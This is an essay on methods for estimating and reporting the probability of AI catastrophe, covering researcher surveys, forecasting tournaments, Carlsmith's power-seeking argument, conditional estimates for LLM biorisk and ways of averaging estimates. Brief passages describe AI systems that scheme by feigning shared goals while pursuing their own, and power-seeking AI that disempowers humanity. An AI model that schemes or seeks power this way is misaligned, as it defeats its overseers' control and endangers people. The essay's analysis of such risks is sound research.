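AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The latest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which it published in September 2026 from answers it had collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. (About a tenth of the people invited responded, and AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.)

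The median of those answers was 10% and the mean was 18%, and either would be a correct headline figure. The median had doubled from 5% in a year, while the mean had risen only from 16.2%. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% without many of them changing their minds. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the researchers gave 10% or more, so the pooled median barely reached 10%.

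The wording of the question also affects the estimate. AI Impacts discusses four versions in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The median was 5% for three of them, including one with a 100-year deadline, and 10% for the one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Disasters from losing control of AI are only some of the disasters AI could cause, so they can't be more likely than the whole set, yet their median was twice as high. Perhaps mentioning control helped researchers imagine how things could go wrong.

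In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. This is strange because it is hard to see what would be left of an occupation once machines could do every task in it. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is 56 years, though different definitions and phrasing may account for some of it. Any estimate of AI risk by a given date depends on forecasts like these.

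*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger difference, but one that is harder to interpret. It describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from bands instead of writing a number, answered a question with the added word "unimpeded", and did so more than two years later. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the gap.

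Careful forecasters can also misdescribe their figures. In *Introducing LEAP*, about its panel of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match. The institute restored the original wording after criticism.

### The 2022 tournament

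*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes in full the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Participants received background material that included earlier estimates, and they explained their reasoning and argued with each other in mixed groups. The Institute rewarded persuasive arguments and used reciprocal scoring, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

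These were the median probabilities of human extinction from AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but 8 times as high for 2100, so the size of the disagreement depends on the deadline. IDM's article on the MIT panel gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which is only the experts' median. The tournament also hasn't shown which group to trust. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

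The Institute also tested the format of the question on members of the public. When it asked for the total risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to one in tens of millions, about a million times lower. Because the two changes were made together, it's unclear which mattered more. Percentages are awkward for tiny probabilities, so the usual format may have pushed answers up, but the list of very unlikely events may also have pulled them down. The public's 5% is clearly weak evidence of any settled belief, but specialists who had spent months on the question might not shift nearly as far.

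The participants' individual answers are public, and they vary widely. Among 88 superforecasters, excluding those who answered exactly zero, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, so the lowest must have been around one in 100 billion or less. The 29 AI experts' answers varied less. Apart from two outliers, they were spread fairly evenly between about one in a thousand and near certainty.

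The range of eleven orders of magnitude is less serious than it sounds, because most of it covers probabilities so small that hardly anyone would act differently on them. The gap between 1% and 50% is less than two orders of magnitude, but it matters far more to a government than the gap between one in a billion and one in 100 billion.

The spread also doesn't measure how unsure any one forecaster was. Each participant gave a single number for each question, and someone who wrote 1% might have kept it whatever they learned or changed it after one good experiment. If A and B had been the only participants in the tournament, both would have written 10% and the spread would have been zero, even though A was ready to move to 1% or 64%.

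## Reporting the risk under each possible answer

A and B would have looked different in the tournament if each had given a separate estimate for each possible answer to the alignment question. Some researchers think forecasters should publish conditional estimates like these instead of a headline figure. A reader who knows more than the forecaster about an open question can use the estimate that applies, and that estimate will still be usable after evidence settles the question.

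Many published estimates already take this form. Aird (2020) keeps them on a separate sheet in a database of existential-risk estimates. For example, the chance that a nuclear war will happen and cause an existential catastrophe goes on the main sheet, while the chance that a nuclear war would cause one if it happened goes on the separate sheet. Aird warns that it is often hard to tell what conditions an estimator had in mind.

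### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to use conditional estimates is to break a catastrophe into steps that must all happen. The forecaster estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiplies:

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

The best-known example for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

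| By 2070... | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
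| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The later rows depend heavily on the assumptions. Carlsmith gives 65% for the fourth premise because he is already assuming that safe systems are hard to build and that people have strong reasons to deploy unsafe ones. He puts the chance that it is false at 35%, mainly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and warn people. For the fifth premise, he notes that $1 trillion of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of ending human control.

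Readers can change any row they disagree with. A reader who is certain that developers will be able to build APS systems by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. Researchers can also investigate each row separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts Carlsmith's premises into a closely related list of claims and examines the evidence for each.

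Carlsmith didn't put much trust in the total. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note about the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner or had become more pessimistic about controlling them.

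### Other people's numbers

Twelve reviewers gave probabilities for the premises of Carlsmith's argument, though a few skipped or merged some. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows some of the answers. The superforecasters' row gives group medians from May 2023.

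| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
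| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer are real examples of A and B, and both put the risk at 2%. But Wallace thinks developers probably won't be able to build APS systems by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer is nearly sure they will be able to. If such systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's remaining estimates would multiply to a 17% chance of disempowerment, while the anonymous reviewer's chance of catastrophe would rise only to 2.5%.

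The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises, even though their total is a fifth of his. Those three multiply to 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters' total is lower because of the last three premises, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. They think developers are more likely to build dangerous systems than Carlsmith does, but they are much more confident that people will stop the damage from spreading.

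They also gave only 40% for the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as mostly an ethical question, so he didn't see why he should defer to good forecasters about it. A single total would have mixed their moral views with their predictions.

Carlsmith moved his own estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions this distant. But he accepted that he had to move somewhat, because higher numbers from them would have made him more confident in his view.

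### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named one way arguments like Carlsmith's can go wrong the "multiple stage fallacy". People break an event into many steps, give each a moderate-sounding probability, and multiply these to get a tiny probability that they would not have given if asked about the event directly.

One cause is reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Suppose an event needs six steps, each 95% likely given the ones before. The true probability is 0.95⁶, or 74%. A cautious person who writes 80% for every step gets 26%. With ten steps the figures are 60% and 11%, so the same caution understates the probability by a larger factor when there are more steps.

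Another cause is failing to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has a 90% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is 45%. Somebody who forgets that the second step depends on the first and multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%. In Carlsmith's chain, a person estimating the fifth premise is supposed to picture a world where people have already failed to prevent a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Governments in that world are probably less competent than the ones the person is used to thinking about.

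The total can also be too low because catastrophe doesn't need every step. For example, a system might start operating by accident without ever having looked attractive to deploy, or scientists might build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith agrees with this objection, calls his product a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that the chain frames the problem as what must go wrong for humanity to lose. One could as easily list what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If five things must go right and each has an 80% chance given the others, the chance of success is only 33%. Someone who accepts both that figure and Carlsmith's 5% still needs to decide how many of the other 62% of futures end badly.

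Carlsmith replies that some events really do need many things to happen, and a forecaster who skips straight to the conclusion may overlook them. So a short argument can produce a number that is too high, and finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again as a list of ways for things to go well. Both versions gave a risk of about 5%. This is weak evidence, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and, as he admits, had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

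Other people's answers are a better test. Two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Soares, raised the fallacy. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. Soares replaced the last five premises with two, gave each 95%, and reached the most pessimistic estimate of all. Long chains of premises may understate the risk, or pessimists may dislike a method that tends to produce low numbers.

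The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave as their total. The fallacy could explain this gap, but so could the use of medians, because the product of medians can differ from the median of people's own products even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three people answer two questions with 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median answer to each question is 10%, and these multiply to 1%, but the three people's own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The right comparison is between each person's product and their own direct estimate of the total, and Good Judgment did ask each superforecaster whether the two differed.

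The fallacy is a reason to check a product against a direct estimate. It doesn't affect the comparison between Wallace and the anonymous reviewer, which depends on where their numbers differ, not on whether either total is right.

### Risk given a capability

A forecaster can also estimate the risk assuming that AI has reached some measurable level of ability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. For the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Such an epidemic would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, but forecasters would face the same kind of problem in estimating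 the risk from a worse pathogen.

Participants gave a baseline estimate and then new estimates for 13 hypothetical findings about what LLMs could do. In one, an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Participants also considered safeguards that would have AI companies keep their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) private and guard against *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Other safeguards would require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

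| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with all the safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts' answers have at least one oddity. Their median risk was slightly lower for enabling half of non-experts to make a live virus than for doing well on a test, although the first sounds considerably more dangerous.

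Most participants thought no LLM would match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Institute established this with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and thinks LLMs had probably met another of the conditions too.

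This is a strong argument for conditional estimates. By the rule of total probability, a forecaster who gave both median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if an LLM matches the virologists, can't have put more than a 20% chance on the condition, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. When o3 met the condition, the 0.3% was out of date because it relied on a bad guess about timing. Anyone who had trusted the 1.5% could go on using it, since it didn't depend on that guess.

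A later survey gives some reason to doubt the 1.5% estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median risk for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline and far below 1.5%. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of these people may never have endorsed the 1.5% and the event was slightly broader, since it also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. However, a broader event should have raised the estimate.

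The survey accompanied a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that are steps towards reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had several LLMs from mid-2025. The forecasters expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete all three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

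So an AI system could match expert virologists on a written test while LLMs gave novices no measurable help with lab work. A condition is only useful if it tracks what raises or lowers the risk, and the forecasters in the 2025 study had estimated the risk given the test result, when they presumably feared the practical ability that the result seemed to indicate.

Parry and colleagues therefore asked the forecasters to estimate the risk under several possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 5% of the LLM group completed the core tasks, the median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% did, compared with 5% of the group with only the internet, it was 0.7%, and if 50% did, it was 1.3%. After seeing the real results, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

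*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes using experts' judgments to map each level of LLM ability to a level of risk, so that anyone who tests a new model can look up its risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes one such exercise for cyberattacks. Researchers showed cybersecurity experts a hacking task and asked them to assume it was the hardest one an LLM could solve. The experts estimated how likely someone with that LLM would be to develop working malware, compared with 25% for someone without one.

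These questions are easy to word badly. When *Scalable Delphi* put the same questions to a panel of experts simulated by an LLM, the answers for one task were inconsistent with the humans' answers. They became consistent when the question stated explicitly which conditional probability to estimate.

Estimates of biological risk have less data behind them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts have decades of incident reports, while sophisticated modern biological attacks have a base rate of practically zero. Asking superforecasters instead may not help. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered it an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given ability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

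### A fact about AI and a level of precaution

In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that the most useful numbers assume both some facts about misalignment and some strategy for reducing the risk. The facts are "latent", meaning that they are already true or false, or will be, but nobody can observe them yet. He uses such numbers to decide which situations to work on, for instance whether to improve the outlook in worlds where developers take great care or in worlds where they take little.

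Another comment in the discussion gives examples of conditions. One is whether *scheming* arises, which means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing its own. Another is whether the leading AI company is responsible and three years ahead of its competitors. With invented numbers, a small table of this kind could look like this:

| Risk of AI takeover if... | Few precautions | Many precautions |
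|---|---|---|
| AI systems scheme | 50% | 20% |
| AI systems don't scheme | 5% | 3% |

A safety researcher can see from the table that precautions cut the risk by 30 percentage points if AI systems scheme and by 2 points if they don't. A headline figure or a list of risks under each fact would not show this. A's 64% for "alignment is hard", for example, is an average over everything people might do if it is hard.

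A table like this needs 64 estimates for six yes-or-no questions, one for each combination of answers. Carlsmith needed only six numbers because his chain stops at the first "no" and leaves out any risk that remains after that. Forecasters who want a full table must limit it to a few questions that matter, and conditional trees are meant to help them choose those questions.

### Risk given a policy and risk caused by it

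Yudkowsky uses "action-conditional doom" for the risk given some course of action. This could mean the probability of catastrophe in the futures where people happen to take the action, or the probability if someone made sure they took it. The same action can seem to increase the risk under one meaning and reduce it under the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. In 200 of them AI is hard to control, and in the other 800 it is easy. Governments can pass a safety law that halves existential risk, from 40% to 20% if AI is hard to control and from 4% to 2% if it is easy. But governments mostly act when they are frightened, so they pass the law in 150 of the 200 futures where AI is hard to control and in only 50 of the 800 where it is easy.

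| | Futures | Risk in each | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control, law | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Hard to control, no law | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Easy to control, law | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Easy to control, no law | 750 | 4% | 30 |

Governments pass the law in 200 futures, and 31 of these end in catastrophe, so the risk given the law is 15.5%. Without the law, 50 of 800 futures end in catastrophe, or 6.25%. A legislator who saw only these two estimates would conclude that the law makes catastrophe about two and a half times as likely.

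To find out what the law does, the legislator should compare passing it in all 1,000 futures with passing it in none. If governments always passed it, there would be 40 catastrophes among the hard futures and 16 among the easy ones, a risk of 5.6%. If they never did, there would be 80 and 32, a risk of 11.2%. The law therefore halves the risk. It looked harmful because governments pass it more often when AI is hard to control.

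This problem with mask mandates led Karger, Monrad and colleagues to ask about a policy that takes effect immediately, and it also applies to capabilities. The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% in the biological study may not equal the risk that a better troubleshooting assistant would cause. If an LLM matches virologists by early 2026, AI in general will also have progressed faster than the experts expected, and they may have had other dangers from that progress in mind.

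Shlegeris's form largely avoids this problem. In the example, the risk in the hard futures is 20% with the law and 40% without it, and in the easy futures it is 2% and 4%. Both comparisons are correct because, once the difficulty of control is fixed, the law provides no further evidence about it. The safeguards question in the biological study is similar, because participants had to assume that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is therefore a more credible estimate of what the safeguards would achieve than a question about only the "risk if governments require screening" would have produced. But forecasters can fix only the facts they think to include, and governments might respond to signs of danger that aren't in the table.

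### Why readers need weights

Some decisions don't require anyone to estimate how likely the conditions are. In the invented table on scheming, precautions lower the risk whether or not AI systems scheme. If the precautions have no downsides, developers should take them.

Suppose a government would accept the cost of precautions only if they reduced the risk by at least 5 percentage points. The precautions would reduce it by 30 points if AI systems scheme and by 2 points if they don't. With a 20% chance of scheming, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2, or 7.6 points, so the government should take the precautions. With a 2% chance, the expected reduction is about 2.6 points, so the government shouldn't. The break-even chance is about 11%. Even if all four conditional estimates were accurate, the government would still need to know whether the chance of scheming is above or below 11%.

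Defenders of conditional estimates can answer that readers should supply their own weights. That works for a reader like Wallace, who has views about when developers will be able to build advanced AI, but it works badly for a minister who has never heard of scheming and has asked for a forecast because experts know more about such things. If A reports only "1%, 10% or 64%", the minister can't tell whether A is worried.

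The experts' weights may also be wrong. In the biological study, someone who planned around the participants' dates would have expected several more years before any LLM matched the virologists, when one was about to. This is a reason to show the weights separately from the conditional estimates, so that readers can correct the weights when a model passes the test early. If the weights had been left out, the minister would have had to guess the date without the experts' help.

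## Reporting a mixture of risk levels

A could save the minister from guessing by reporting the weights too: a 60% chance that the risk is 1%, a 30% chance that it is 10%, and a 10% chance that it is 64%. Some people who favour this format want forecasters to publish the mixture alongside the average. Others think the average misleads people and has led them to overstate the risk from AI.

### What a spread over a probability can mean

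A's credence in catastrophe is 10%, and A knows this, so it sounds odd for A to say "the risk is probably 1%, but it could be 64%". The 1% and the 64% must describe something other than A's credence.

For engineers, that something is usually a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each giving something that could go wrong, how likely it is, and how much harm it would do. They extended the definition to cover uncertainty about the likelihoods by separating probability (a degree of belief) from frequency (how often something happens over many repetitions). An engineer who doesn't know how often severe earthquakes hit a site might give a "probability of frequency", such as a credence of 0.7 that they hit once every thousand years and 0.3 that they hit once every hundred.

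*[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a simpler example. A friend has a coin that may be biased either way and tosses three heads in a row. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now have an 80% credence that the next toss will be heads. But they should still be very unsure about the coin's bias, because there is a 95% chance that its long-run frequency of heads is between about 40% and 99%. If the fourth toss is tails, their credence should drop to 67%. Someone who already knew that the coin lands heads 80% of the time would stay at 80%.

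Human extinction has no long-run frequency, because it can happen only once. A forecaster can imagine a thousand worlds similar to ours and estimate how many end in catastrophe, but must decide which worlds count as similar.

Alternatively, the spread may describe what the forecaster might come to believe. The forum's entry on *Credal resilience* calls a credence more resilient the less someone expects new evidence to change it. For example, a person might be 50% sure that a fair coin will land heads and 50% sure that tomorrow's wind will blow more to the north than to the south. Checking a weather forecast would change the second credence, but hardly anything they could find out in practice would change the first.

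Forecasters can state an estimate's resilience in a sentence, such as "12%, but after another week's work I'd expect to be about 4 points away from that". They then no longer need to round 12% to 10% to avoid sounding too sure, which is a common reason for rounding. Anyone who multiplies the rounded figure by other estimates carries forward an error of a sixth.

Forecasters who call a credence fragile need to say what evidence they have in mind. Anyone alive in 2101 will know that humanity survived the century, so in one sense every credence about extinction by 2100 will change completely. A credence can also be fragile without ever changing, because many people will never check the evidence that would change it. Forecasters could quote two prices, as a currency dealer does. Someone who puts the risk at 6% might buy a bet on extinction only if its price implied a risk below 2%, and sell one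 only if it implied a risk above 16%, for fear that the other party knew more. But the gap between the prices would also depend on how rich and how cautious the forecaster was.

Finally, the spread may reflect disagreement between people, as it did among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. If ten people say 1% and ten say 19%, their answers average 10% and form two peaks on a graph, just as one person's equal mixture of those risk levels would, even if all twenty people are sure of their answers.

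### Whether the argument is sound

Some mixtures need only two parts. Suppose scientists write a report concluding that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the scientists have really estimated the probability of catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. A reader who wants the overall probability has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

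P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given flawed) × P(flawed)

This is the rule of total probability, with the soundness of the argument as the open question. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of that total comes from the case where the argument is flawed, so if the catastrophe did happen, the report would almost certainly have been mistaken.

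One in a thousand isn't a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would end in retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and plenty of flawed papers never do. They also divide the ways in which an argument can fail:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

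Here, a theory is general, like Newton's mechanics, and a model applies it to a particular asteroid. Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

In general, a flaw in an argument could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower than the estimate. When the estimate is one in a billion, though, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt about an argument for near-certain doom should lower the estimate. The correction is negligible for moderate estimates. Ord and colleagues compare a change from 10% to 10.001% with a change from 0.001% to 0.002%, which doubles the estimate.

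The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability that it would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the physicists have made a mistake, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if they have, the resulting risk is 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure. Nobody should therefore have used 10⁻⁴⁰ as their own credence, although this calculation doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

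The formula also applies to people who are confident that AI is safe, and their arguments are less secure than a physicist's. In an invented example, a skeptic's reasoning implies a risk of 0.1%, but the skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and would put the risk at 5% if it were. The skeptic should report an overall risk of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, most of which comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

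The method's weakness is that no argument supports the 5%, because it is the risk if the skeptic's argument has failed. Someone who put 50% there could make any reassuring report sound alarming. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these terms, but think that crude ones are enough to change how people should read very low estimates. They also suggest finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

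### How dangerous AI is

A's mixture is over how hard alignment is. The forum post describes a broader one. Harriet can't decide between three views of AI:

- There is a 5% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself until nobody can stop it, in which case the risk is close to 100%.
- There is a 70% chance that progress will be slow enough for smaller accidents to warn people, in which case the risk is about 1%.
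- There is a 25% chance that AI is in another bubble and real AGI is a century away, in which case the risk is about one in a trillion.

The weighted average is 5.7%, and 5 points of that come from the first view. Harriet's mixture shows which news should matter to her. If she read that biological laboratories are less secure than she thought, she might double the 1% in the second view, which would raise the total to 6.4%. If she became certain that AI can't rapidly improve itself, she would drop the first view, and the total would fall to about 0.7%.

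### Many factors and an empty galaxy

Harriet has a single list of possibilities, but when an estimate is a product of several uncertain numbers, as Carlsmith's is, a forecaster can give each number its own distribution. Kaplan (1981) proposed this for earthquakes in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*. He argued that analysts are almost always significantly uncertain about the numbers they put into a calculation, so they should replace each number with a probability distribution and calculate with those.

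The best-known use of the idea is to explain why humans see no sign of aliens when the galaxy has so many stars, a puzzle the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950. Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

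The toy example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

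Sandberg and colleagues instead have a computer pick a random value for each factor, multiply the values, and repeat this many times. The galaxy turns out empty in 21% of cases. A few low values are enough to make the product tiny, and in those cases the galaxy is probably empty.

They did the same with real estimates. When they drew each factor of the Drake equation at random from published guesses, the mean number of civilisations was 53 million but the median was 100, and there was a 30% chance that the expected number was below one. With their own, wider distributions, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance rose to 52%.

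In the toy example, the average number of civilisations is 100 under both methods, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But the chance of there being no civilisations differs between the methods. Some random draws give thousands of civilisations and many give almost none, though the draws average 100.

### The same method applied to AI

In 2022 a health economist applied this method to AI for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AGI, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate.

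The economist surveyed 42 people from three online communities with an interest in AI risk. Fourteen of them considered themselves experts, at least marginally. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming someone builds AGI. Pooling the answers to each question and multiplying the results gave 18.7%, not far from the Fund's figure.

The economist then ran a simulation with 5,000 imaginary forecasters, giving each one a randomly chosen respondent's answer to the first question, another's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied each forecaster's six answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The economist gave 1.6% as a best estimate of the risk but put more weight on the claim that humanity probably lives in a world where the risk is below 3%.

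The low results arise because a low answer changes a product more than a high one can. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

The economist's case for looking at the whole distribution doesn't depend on the 1.6%. Suppose the average house in an area has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. An electrician called Smith wired some of the houses so badly that they have a 50% chance, and the rest have a 1% chance, so no house has a 10% risk. An owner should first find out who wired the house, then replace the wiring or sell if it was Smith, and do very little if it wasn't. Similarly, the economist thinks funders should prepare separate strategies for a high-risk world and a low-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one they are in.

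### Which average to use

The 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate one, a forecaster converts each risk into odds, takes the weighted average of the logarithms, and converts the result back into a probability. For A, this is:

0.6 × ln(1/99) + 0.3 × ln(1/9) + 0.1 × ln(64/36) = −3.36

The odds are therefore e to the power of −3.36, or about 0.035 to 1, which is a probability of 3.4%. A's median, the level that the risk is as likely to be at or below as at or above, is only 1%, because the 1% has more than half of the weight. So A's mixture has three possible summaries:

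| Summary | Risk | Catastrophes it implies in 1,000 cases like A's |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 100 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.4% | 34 |
| Median | 1% | 10 |

Only the first gives the right number of catastrophes. If A's beliefs are accurate, alignment will be easy in 600 of the 1,000 cases, and 6 of those will end in catastrophe. It will be moderate in 300, with 30 catastrophes, and hard in 100, with 64. Anyone who used the geometric mean would accept $5 for the $100 ticket and lose $5 on average. A can still truthfully say that the risk is probably 1%, as long as nobody mistakes the 1% for A's probability of catastrophe.

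Critics of the essay made this objection in several ways. One noted that the essay's results gave a 5% chance that the risk is 50% or more, which alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points, so the total can't be 1.6%. Another proposed a game in which a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, so the player should accept a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which would make the same bet look terrible.

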